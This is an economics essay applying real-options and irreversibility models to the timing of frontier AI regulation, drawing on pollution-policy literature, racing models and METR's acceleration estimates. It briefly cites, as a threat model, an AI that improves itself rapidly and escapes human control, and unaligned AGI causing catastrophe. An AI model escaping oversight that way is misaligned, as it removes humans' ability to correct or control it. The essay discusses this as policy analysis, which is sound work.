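In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) worked through the same problem for pollution. The sunk cost of a rule is what society spends or forgoes because of the rule and cannot recover by repealing it, such as the price of the scrubbers that a coal plant has to install. The sunk benefit is the harm the rule prevents that a later rule could not undo, such as damage to a lake that would stay acidic for decades. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Leaving out the sunk cost makes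 early regulation look better than it is, and leaving out the sunk benefit makes it look worse.

### Regulating a pollutant now or in ten years

In Pindyck's example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. The pollutant builds up in the environment, and about 2% of it decays each year. Every ton does $20 of harm each year it remains. In ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and then stay there. The government can end all emissions with a rule that costs $2 billion, and Pindyck first assumes that this cost is entirely sunk. The government can adopt the rule now, or wait ten years and adopt it only if the harm turns out to be high. The discount rate is 4%.

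If emissions continued forever, the harm they caused would be worth

H(θ) = Eθ / (r(r + δ))

in today's money, where E is the yearly emissions, θ the yearly harm per ton, r the discount rate and δ (delta) the decay rate. At $20 a ton this comes to $2.5 billion. A conventional analyst would subtract the $2 billion cost, find a net benefit of $0.5 billion and recommend the rule.

Pindyck instead compared acting now with waiting. Let K be the cost of the rule and T the number of years until the decision. Then

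cost of acting now = K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion

gain from acting now = H(20)(1 − e^(−rT)) + ½H(10)e^(−rT) = $0.824 billion + $0.419 billion = $1.243 billion.

The cost of adopting the rule now is lost flexibility, because a government that waits keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has only a 50% chance of needing to spend it. Adopting it now prevents the harm from ten more years of emissions, including the harm they would go on doing afterwards. It also prevents some later harm if the pollutant turns out to be mild, since a government that had waited would then never adopt the rule. The cost exceeds these gains by $0.087 billion, so the government should wait, even though the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

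The calculation has the same structure as the factory example. Compared with never regulating, acting now is worth $0.5 billion. Waiting offers a 50% chance of preventing $3.75 billion of harm for $2 billion, which is worth $0.875 billion on average, or $0.587 billion after ten years of discounting. Waiting is therefore ahead by $0.087 billion again. The result depends heavily on when the news arrives. If it came after five years, waiting would be ahead by $0.216 billion. If it took more than 14 years, the government should act now.

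The pollutant's persistence matters at least as much. When Pindyck lowered the decay rate from 2% to 1% a year, each ton did damage for longer, and the gain from acting now rose to $1.492 billion. The cost stayed at $1.330 billion, so acting now became the better choice by $0.162 billion.

### The good news principle

Pindyck next made the future more uncertain by replacing the two possible harms of $10 and $30 with $0 and $40, which have the same average. This weakened the argument for acting early, even though the bad case was now worse. The gain from acting now fell to $0.824 billion and the cost did not change, so waiting was better by $0.506 billion. Waiting was still better, by $0.341 billion, even when the pollutant decayed at only 1% a year.

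This follows from comparing a government that acted at once with one that waited. If the news is bad, the government that waited adopts the rule in year ten, and from then on both prevent the same emissions. If the news is good, the government that acted at once has spent $2 billion on a problem that turned out to be small, and the smaller the problem, the more it regrets the expense. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". He adapted it from economist Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle", under which a firm deciding whether to delay an investment should consider only the outcomes that would make it regret investing.

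The principle relies on a mean-preserving spread, in which the possible outcomes move further apart while their average stays the same. In Pindyck's comparison, the bad case can get worse only if the good case gets better by the same amount. Suppose instead that the bad case worsens from $30 to $40 a ton while the good case stays at $10. The average future harm rises from $20 to $25 a ton, so pollution from the first ten years does more damage later. The gain from acting now is then about $1.395 billion, more than the $1.330 billion cost, so the government should act.

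People often say that AI's effects have become more uncertain. This can mean that only the range of possible harm has widened, or that the average expected harm has risen too. An expert who now thinks AI could prove either harmless or worse than expected has widened the range but kept about the same average, which favours waiting. An expert who has just seen a model find a new way to attack power grids has probably raised their estimate of the average harm as well, which can favour acting.

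### Rules that a government can partly reverse

Few rules are as permanent as the one in the basic example, so Pindyck let the government repeal the rule in year ten and recover part of its cost, for instance because companies could stop paying for cleaner fuel. If it could recover 90%, the cost of acting now would fall from $1.330 billion to $0.726 billion. The gain would also fall, because pollution would resume after a repeal, but it would fall by less, to $0.824 billion. Acting now would therefore be better by $0.098 billion.

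A moderately reversible rule does much worse. If the pollutant proves mild, repealing the rule still allows $1.25 billion of harm, valued in year ten, so repeal is worthwhile only if it recovers more than 62.5% of the original $2 billion cost. Below that share, the government would keep the rule anyway, so a rule whose costs are half recoverable is no better in this example than one whose costs are entirely sunk. Acting now beats waiting only if the government can recover more than about 75%.

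Pindyck added that if companies thought a rule might be repealed in year ten, they would delay some permanent investments until they knew, which would raise the recoverable share. An expiry date in a law could have a similar effect, though companies that delayed investing might also comply less fully in the meantime.

He also considered a government that can choose how far to cut emissions, where each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, the government should wait. If every ton costs $3,000 less, so that the first costs $1,000, it does better to cut emissions by about 61% immediately. It can no longer tailor the cut to what it learns later, but it sinks less money and prevents more harm. Cheap early measures can therefore make sense even when it is better to delay an expensive rule.

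### What the terms mean for AI

Each part of the pollution example has a rough counterpart in AI policy.

| Term in the model | Pollution example | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of the rule | $2 billion for ending emissions | Money spent on compliance, and the benefits of models that companies delayed or never built |
| Share recoverable on repeal | None at first, then 90% | Compliance work that stops, and products that companies can still launch |
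| Decay rate | 2% or 1% a year | How quickly a capability that has spread stops being dangerous |
| Time until the decision | 10 years | Time until a government has better evidence and can pass a rule |

A duty to publish safety plans causes only small irreversible losses. A licensing system could cause larger ones by delaying a model that would have helped researchers find a drug. Repealing the system the next year would not undo the deaths of patients in the meantime. Compliance budgets are much easier to measure than lost benefits of this kind, so an estimate of irreversible losses based on budgets alone will probably be too low.

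How much society could recover by repealing a rule depends partly on politics. Pindyck thought that environmental policies carry large political sunk costs because they are hard to adopt and hard to change once in place. He also accepted that it may be too extreme to assume complete irreversibility. With AI, society would recover much of what it gave up if developers could simply resume a paused project, but little if their engineers and investors had moved abroad.

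The decay rate has to describe how quickly the harm fades, not just how long the files last. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as programmers fix those flaws. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer. A single decay rate for "AI" would hide these differences, and changing the rate by only one percentage point changed Pindyck's result.

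The time until the decision is probably shorter than ten years for AI, and in Pindyck's formula a shorter delay makes waiting more attractive. If the news came after two years, waiting would be worth $0.308 billion more than acting now. But his factories emit the same amount every year, while AI developers might spread more dangerous capabilities in two years than they had in the previous ten. The release of a single model could also cause harm all at once, and a formula based on steady accumulation would then understate the harm a short delay can do.

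### If a later rule works less well

Pindyck assumed that a rule adopted in year ten would stop emissions just as completely as one adopted today. This may not hold for AI. By the time a government acts, people may already have copied the models it wants to control, or developers may be able to build them with less training compute than the rule covers.

The figures in the rest of this part are this report's own calculation, using Pindyck's equations and basic values. Suppose the later rule still costs $2 billion but prevents only part of the harm from emissions after year ten. The government adopts that rule only if the harm turns out to be $30 a ton, which has a probability of 50%. If the rule fails to prevent a share s of the later harm, the case for acting now grows by

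s × ½H(30)e^(−rT) = s × $1.257 billion.

Each 10 percentage points of lost effectiveness therefore raises the value of acting now, relative to waiting, by about $0.126 billion. Waiting was ahead by only $0.087 billion, so acting now becomes better once the later rule is about 7% less effective than the early one. At 20%, acting now is better by about $0.165 billion. Beyond about 47%, the later rule isn't worth its cost even if the news is bad, so a government that waits will never regulate. Acting now is then better by $0.5 billion, the same as in the conventional comparison with no rule.

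Lost effectiveness also weakens the good news principle. The bad case made no difference to Pindyck's comparison because a government that had waited could still stop all further emissions. If the later rule can't stop all of them, the severity of the bad case matters. With possible harms of $0 and $40, each 10 points of lost effectiveness shifts the comparison by about $0.168 billion in favor of acting now. But waiting has a much larger initial advantage in that version, so the later rule has to be about 30% less effective before acting now is better.

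Early rules can be ineffective too, since a government that knows little may aim at the wrong harm. If a rule adopted now missed 10% of the harm and nobody could correct it in year ten, acting now would be worth $0.25 billion less, about twice the effect of the same flaw in a later rule. Acting now would then be better only if the later rule were about 27% less effective than Pindyck assumed. The comparison thus depends on whether ignorance reduces the value of an early rule more than the technology's spread reduces the value of a later one.

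Pindyck chose these pollution figures to illustrate the method. They show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, but they are not estimates of the costs or benefits of regulating AI.

### What other models found

Economists have built several more models in which both pollution and its control are hard to reverse, mostly to study climate change. They disagree about which irreversibility matters more.

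Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described the choice as one between emitting too little and investing too little. A society that expects to learn more may want to cut emissions now in case the damage proves permanent, or hold off on buying pollution controls that could turn out to be useless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports that in an earlier version of Kolstad's model, faster learning lowers initial emissions if controls involve no sunk cost, but can raise or lower them if at least part of the cost is sunk.

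Kolstad then quantified the problem in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, using an empirical model of the climate and the economy. He found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. Only the sunk cost of controls affected the result. Kolstad had represented the irreversibility of emissions as a ban on negative emissions, since nobody could quickly remove greenhouse gases from the air. The ban made no difference because society never wanted to remove them in his simulations. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) states more generally that irreversible climate change adds value to early action only if there is some chance of hitting such a limit.

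In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher thought that Kolstad's definitions explained much of his result. He had treated durable pollution controls as sunk. Narain and Fisher noted that durable equipment may still be cheap to convert to another use, and counted controls as irreversible only if society could not convert them into something it wanted. They also required that greenhouse gases barely decay. With these definitions, the irreversibility of emissions had a stronger effect than the irreversibility of controls. When society could not influence the risk of a catastrophe, making controls irreversible raised consumption by less than 1%. When lower emissions reduced that risk, making controls irreversible had no effect.

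Five years later, in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, Fisher and Narain (2003) used a two-period model and again found that sunk controls reduce early investment and that lasting greenhouse gases increase it, but this time the effect of sunk controls was larger. The directions of the two effects seem fairly secure, but which one is larger can change even when the same people study the same problem.

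Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, found that the answer depends on the cost of the policy. In their model, society chooses how much to pollute and can pay once to clean up what has accumulated. If the clean-up costs less than about $10 a ton, society should pollute more than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities, because it can clean up later. Above that cost, it should pollute less. Their main case used a cost of $27.28 a ton, taken from a standard climate model, so the irreversibility of pollution outweighed that of the policy. They expected the result to be weaker if society could clean up more than once.

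In Pindyck's example, the government has to spend money it can't recover to prevent pollution, so an expensive rule favours waiting. In Pommeret and Prieur's case, society can simply emit less and spends unrecoverable money only if it has to repair the damage, so an expensive clean-up favours restraint. A developer that holds back a model's weights is closer to the second case, because it can still publish them later.

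In their model, greater uncertainty lowered the amount that society should pollute but raised the level of harm at which it should pay for the clean-up. Uncertainty about AI could likewise justify both a cautious release and a delay in adopting a costly rule.

Pindyck also built a version of his model in which the government can act at any time rather than at only two dates. With his main values, the benefits of a rule had to be more than twice its cost before the government should adopt it. That ratio is unreliable because Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, showed that his published solutions to such models contained a subtle error, though it does not affect the ten-year example. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple rule when uncertainty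 about the environment is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposite effects. When that uncertainty is large enough, their model favours acting at once, whereas Pindyck found the opposite when he widened the range of possible harms.

Charles Sims and David Finnoff (2014) added a point of no return in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, which studies Asian carp, an invasive fish that has spread up the Mississippi River towards the Great Lakes. Nobody expects to be able to remove the carp once they are established in the lakes, but the measures that might keep them out have large sunk costs. Sims and Finnoff compare the point at which the damage becomes irreversible with the point at which the problem is serious enough to justify the sunk cost of a response. Society can avoid the damage if a response becomes worthwhile first, but not if the damage becomes irreversible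 first, even with the best possible timing.

Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that the sunk cost of policy often has a larger effect than irreversible damage. They then examine the case where the tipping point is unknown. Their results suggest that long-running disputes over environmental policy may come partly from different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is and different ideas of what precaution means. When presenting this work, Sims also listed political inflexibility as one reason policies are hard to reverse.

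For AI, the point of no return would come when a dangerous capability had spread too widely to recall. That could happen before the evidence of danger was strong enough to justify the sunk cost of a rule. A government could then correctly weigh the value of waiting and still regulate too late to contain the capability.

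## Does leaving AI unregulated count as waiting?

In Pindyck's example, a government that holds back keeps $2 billion it may never need to spend. Rinehart makes a similar case for AI. He starts with the "pacing problem", the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law. He thinks lawmakers should often leave this gap open for a while, though people usually want them to close it quickly, because lawmakers who change the rules for every new invention are likely to get some of the rules wrong.

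In the rest of his argument, he treats unused authority as a real option. Regulators who don't act now can still decide to act later. A new statute uses up that option, at least until legislators find the votes to amend it. The statute's benefits must therefore exceed its costs by enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

Rinehart also argues that AI is already governed, even without a new statute. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies that mislead or harm consumers, the government can recall dangerous products, and courts have decided many cases about algorithmic discrimination. He considers a statute only one way to govern an industry, and often the least efficient one when the industry is changing quickly.

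He accepts that this flexibility creates legal uncertainty for companies, which is partly why large technology firms ask for a single federal law. But he thinks badly designed state laws could be worse than the uncertainty. He would leave speculative risks to the federal government. He considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

### The default path

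In Arrow and Fisher's land problem, the planner controls the land, so if they do nothing the forest is still there next year. A legislature doesn't have that control over AI. If it makes no new rule, developers go on training more capable models and may publish the weights of some of them. Publishing weights is irreversible, so anything legislators learn afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

The earlier release example shows how much this matters. Releasing the capability at once was worth 20, and holding it back until the evidence arrived was worth 28. Suppose now that a developer makes the decision, and that without a new rule there is a probability p that the release happens before the evidence arrives. For society, legislative waiting is then worth

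28 − 8p.

If p is zero, waiting is worth 28, as in the land problem. If release is certain, waiting is worth 20, the same as society would get by releasing at once. A temporary ban on release would be worth 8p more than waiting, minus the cost of the ban. With a 75% chance of release, the ban is worthwhile if it costs less than 6.

Rinehart is still right that a legislature may avoid the cost of an unnecessary rule by waiting. But unlike Pindyck, he leaves out the harm done in the meantime. Waiting preserves the government's option to regulate, but society may lose the option to withhold a dangerous model. An argument for waiting has to compare these two effects, not just cite "the value of waiting".

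### Who is waiting?

People use "waiting" for at least three different situations in this debate.

| Situation | What continues | What stays open | What society may lose meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers wait | Development, release and use | Which rule to write | Control over capabilities that spread |
| Developers wait | Safety research and the use of existing models | Whether to build or release the next model | The benefits of the delayed models |
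| Government prepares while developers carry on | Development, release and use | Which rule to write, with a shorter delay before it takes effect | Public money, and control over capabilities that spread before the rule |

Only a delay by developers resembles leaving the forest standing. Supporters of pacing want developers to deliberately slow frontier development while safety research continues. Rinehart defends delay by lawmakers, and Bullock wants governments to build the capacity to regulate in the meantime.

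Holding back a model and holding back a law are different kinds of waiting, and an argument about one is easily mistaken for an argument about the other. Arrow and Fisher's result supports holding back a model, so citing it to support holding back a law is a mistake. Conversely, if a delayed model would have helped doctors, that counts against making developers wait, but not against a government hiring experts while development continues.

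Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, draws a similar distinction for companies considering adopting AI. A company can deploy a system fully, wait for better ones, or run a pilot, which earns little but teaches the staff how to use the technology. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than plain waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns to do exceeds the pilot's cost. A government could judge its preparations the same way, by whether they would improve or speed up a later rule enough to justify the expense.

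Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to postpone full deployment, because a system installed today may benefit from only a small part of later improvements. This partly supports Rinehart, because a detailed statute written for today's models could also become outdated. Tewari proposes a modular system that the company can upgrade cheaply. The nearest legal equivalent is probably a short statute that lets a regulator update the technical details.

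### Does a legislature that passes nothing hold an option?

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warned that business writers were applying the term "real option" too loosely, to almost any series of investments. An option protects its holder only because the holder can abandon the project when the news is bad, so spending in small steps does not limit a company's losses if nobody is ever willing to stop. In Tewari's summary of their test, the holder needs a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision to make later. The test was meant for companies, but it also applies to a legislature that passes nothing.

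Congress does have a credible right to regulate AI later, since it will have the same authority next year as it has today. The states' right is less secure because the House draft would override their AI laws for three years. Any legislature may also be able to achieve less with its authority as time passes. Adner and Levinthal noted that competitors can make a company's option expire at a time nobody can predict. A developer that publishes a model's weights could likewise end a government's option to contain that model.

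The second condition is harder to meet. The buyer of a share option can lose only its price, and a company running one of Tewari's pilots can lose only the pilot's cost. A legislature that waits spends nothing at first, but society bears any harm that occurs in the meantime. Pindyck could calculate that harm because his factories emitted a known amount each year. Nobody can put a similar limit on the harm from AI. Courts can order a developer to pay damages, but a bankrupt developer cannot compensate people for a catastrophe. In this respect, waiting is closer to selling insurance than to buying an option, because the legislature saves a modest known cost and society takes on a risk of unknown size.

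The later decision is often never made. Unlike a share option, a business project usually has no expiry date and no market price to check, and nobody can prove that it would fail with more time or in another market. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had agreed to end but kept reprieving. Adner and Levinthal recommended strict deadlines and milestones, but admitted that these can make a firm abandon an unexpected discovery.

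Legislators can always defend another year's delay, because nobody can prove that next year's evidence won't be better. A legislature could solve this by setting a date for its decision and stating what evidence it will look for and what rule it would adopt in response. It would then have a real decision ahead of it and could claim some option value for the delay. A legislature that has simply failed to pass a bill can't claim that value, although the bill may have been a bad one.

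### Why developers do not wait

The risk of losing a market to a rival can give AI developers reason to build at once. Without that risk, option theory seems to favor waiting, because developers spend huge sums on models whose value and dangers they can't predict, and they can't recover the money if a model disappoints. In Dixit and Pindyck's factory example, where no other firm could build the factory, waiting a year was worth 773 and building at once was worth 600. If there is a probability q that a rival captures the market during the year, waiting is worth 773 × (1 − q), and the firm should build at once when q is above about 22%.

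Competition does not always make developers rush. The economist Helen Weeds found in 2002 that if a technology is uncertain enough, rivals may both hold back at first. How much developers rush also depends on how much the winner gains.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, calculates the effect for two firms that are each developing a model. A model gets better and safer the longer a firm works on it, but the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Each firm can gain by releasing just before the other, so both move their releases earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second. In Qi's main example, they release at time 0.38, while a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40 and the best time for society is 2.64. If a perfect model has a quality of 1, the two firms release theirs at about 0.32, compared with 0.93 at the best time for society.

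Even a law that requires waiting may not produce safer models. Qi finds that if a regulator imposes a review period during which firms cannot change their models, firms submit them earlier to keep their place in the race. A review half as long as the original development time leaves the release date at 0.38 but lowers quality to about 0.17. A minimum standard avoids this because firms have to keep working until their models meet it. However, Qi assumes that a better model is always safer, which is reasonable when the danger is errors or unreliability, but not when it is the model's skill at hacking.

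One might expect developers to slow down if the possible harm is a catastrophe that would hurt them too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and is worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, the payoffs are

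leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect a loss.

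For example, suppose the cost is 10, the chance of alignment is 80% and the loser's share is zero. Players race when AGI is worth more than 12.5. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each of them, deployment makes sense only when AGI is worth more than 137.5. Doubling that loss raises the deployment threshold to 262.5 but leaves the racing threshold at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. Sharing the prize could close the region, but with the original numbers the loser would have to receive about 48%.

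Developers who trust their own AGI more than their rivals' have another reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%, going first prevents an expected loss of 10% of D, or 50 in this example. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if AGI were worth nothing.

Tan's result relies on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. If holding back could persuade the rival to do the same, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out when a player compares deploying with holding back. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the loss from the catastrophe would exceed the winner's gain. Tan also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and does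 not calculate the value of the option to wait.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such a response. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. When the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

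If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race does end. The firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would go if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. At that upper limit, the percentage gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a monopolist stops at a technology level of about 1.9, with a 44% chance of disaster along the way, while competition can carry the firms to about 3.5, with a 78% chance of disaster along the way.

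A firm that stops racing falls behind until its rival notices, and if that takes too long, both firms may keep racing until there is a disaster. The same happens when each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can backfire by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

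In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk makes firms stop earlier, but in Tan's, a worse catastrophe doesn't change what the players do. Public statements by AI executives fit either model. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A month later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Qi reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone would help nobody if rival labs carried on.

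If executives mean what they say, a law that binds every competing developer could give each one an option to wait that it doesn't have on its own. Without such a law, a legislature can't count on developers to wait while it studies the problem.

### How much changes in a year

The downside of waiting a year depends partly on how far the technology advances in that year. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

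METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

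The central estimate is that AI models now advance about twice as fast as they used to. At that pace, if lawmakers study AI for a year, the models will advance about as much as they used to in two years. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, a year of study would equal 17 months of progress at the old pace, and if it is 3 times, three years. At the central estimate, a bill that takes two years to pass could be out of date by the equivalent of four years of progress at the old pace when it takes effect.

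The pace may also keep rising. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. To double the pace of progress through algorithms alone, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute equally, this takes four to nine times as much work, and perhaps ten times once the easiest ideas have run out. Anthropic's staff report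 a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the trend just as alarming but lists reasons it might not continue, including that the estimates could be wrong or the labs could choose to stop.

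Faster progress somewhat strengthens the case for regulating now, because more can go wrong during a delay, but also the case for waiting, because a rule written for today's models becomes outdated sooner. The index measures what models can do, not how dangerous they are or how widely they have spread, so doubling the pace would not necessarily double the harm from waiting.

The investigation also shows how hard it is for outsiders to know when to act. The holder of a share option can see the share's price, but here the developer controls most of the data. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe,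 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on 5 November, so a legislature relying on that warning would have lost nearly four months before its debate began.

### Replies to the default-path objection

Most AI development is easier to reverse than bulldozing a forest. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, so another year of training may leave governments almost as much control as before. The objection that leaving AI unregulated isn't waiting is much stronger when a developer is about to publish weights. It would also be stronger if the danger came from development itself, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Their most extreme example is an AI that starts improving itself rapidly and escapes human control, which could happen without any public release.

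The objection also requires that AI might cause serious harm and that a delay would have a good chance of revealing that harm in time. Showing that AI will change the world permanently is not enough. The industrial revolution did too, and few people today wish that governments had stopped it to preserve their options.

Rinehart answers critics who say we can't afford to wait by arguing that regulators already have strong tools. His case is stronger in one respect than when he wrote in February 2025, because three states have since passed laws on frontier AI. But many of the powers he lists work only after something has gone wrong. The FTC can punish a company for deceiving its customers, and a recall can remove a faulty product from shops, but neither can bring back copied weights. Some of his 500 documents are standards or other guidance that may not bind private developers. Detecting a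 problem also has limited value unless someone has the authority to act on it, and the three state laws rely mainly on disclosure.

The reply about other countries is harder to answer. Qi points out that companies can release a model earlier in places without strict rules, and Fudenberg and Koh think that their model may also describe competition between the United States and China. Suppose that even with a national ban there is a probability f that someone releases an equivalent capability before the evidence arrives. In the release example, the ban is then worth

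8 × (p − f)

minus its cost. With a 75% chance of release without the ban and a 50% chance with it, the ban is worth 2 before costs, compared with 6 if it had prevented release everywhere. If the ban makes no difference to the chance of release, the country pays for it and preserves nothing.

A country's restraint could change f. If rivals can see that the country has stopped and trust it not to restart secretly, they may slow down too, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. But if they behave like Tan's players, they will use the time to get ahead.

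## Do we learn about AI's dangers by waiting or by using it?

The wild-corn example assumed that people learn just as much if they wait, which may not be true of AI. People may discover a harm as time passes, even if the technology doesn't advance. This is learning by waiting. Or they may discover it only by building and using more capable models, which is learning by doing. A pause allows the first kind of learning but postpones the second.

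Economists have built models of AI regulation on each assumption, and their advice differs accordingly.

### If time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each of many sectors can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

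Let μ (mu) be the probability that the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ (lambda) a year. As long as nothing has happened, the probability falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a probability of 20% and set λ at 0.05, so a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability then falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. It falls at this rate no matter how many sectors have switched. They made this assumption mainly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

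If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη[O/(r − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(r − gₙ)].

Here O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, gₒ and gₙ are the rates at which the two technologies improve, and r is the discount rate. The harm after a disaster is d times the new technology's output, and η (eta) is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster happens this year and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by what the sector would then lose. That loss includes all the old technology's future output and the amount by which the new technology's harm exceeds its output.

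In their numerical example, the two technologies start out equally good and the old one improves by 2% a year. The discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and d ranges from 1 to 5. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, then by year 30 it produces about 20% more than the old one, and the probability of a disaster is down to 5%. A sector with a d of 2 should switch at that point, because its expected loss from switching is about 18% of the old output. A sector with a d of 3 should wait, because its expected loss is about 29%. Adoption therefore starts with the sectors where harm would be mildest, speeds up as people become more confident, and takes about 40 years to complete.

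If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower because, in this model, the harm grows along with the technology's abilities. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times. The benefits grow too, but most of them come so far in the future that a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. The faster-improving technology should still enter its first sectors sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it should spread more slowly from there.

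Acemoglu and Lensman found that this result reverses where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, so a faster-improving technology should then spread faster. The size of the original effect also depends heavily on 3.8% being so close to the 4% discount rate. The timescale in the example depends on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If that took five years on average instead of 20, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 21 years.

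Even so, the argument is relevant to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. If the possible harm is large and grows with the models' abilities, faster progress may be a reason to adopt AI more slowly, although people often treat it as a reason to adopt AI sooner. Private firms would probably speed up adoption because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use sector by sector or, if that is too difficult, banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

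### If only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying AI in a few sectors first. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes this the central assumption. In his model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Let x be the share of possible uses it adopts in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices by the second period is also x. After a quiet first period, the probability of harm becomes

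μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ).

If nobody adopts AI, a quiet period teaches nothing. If everybody does, a quiet period proves that AI is safe.

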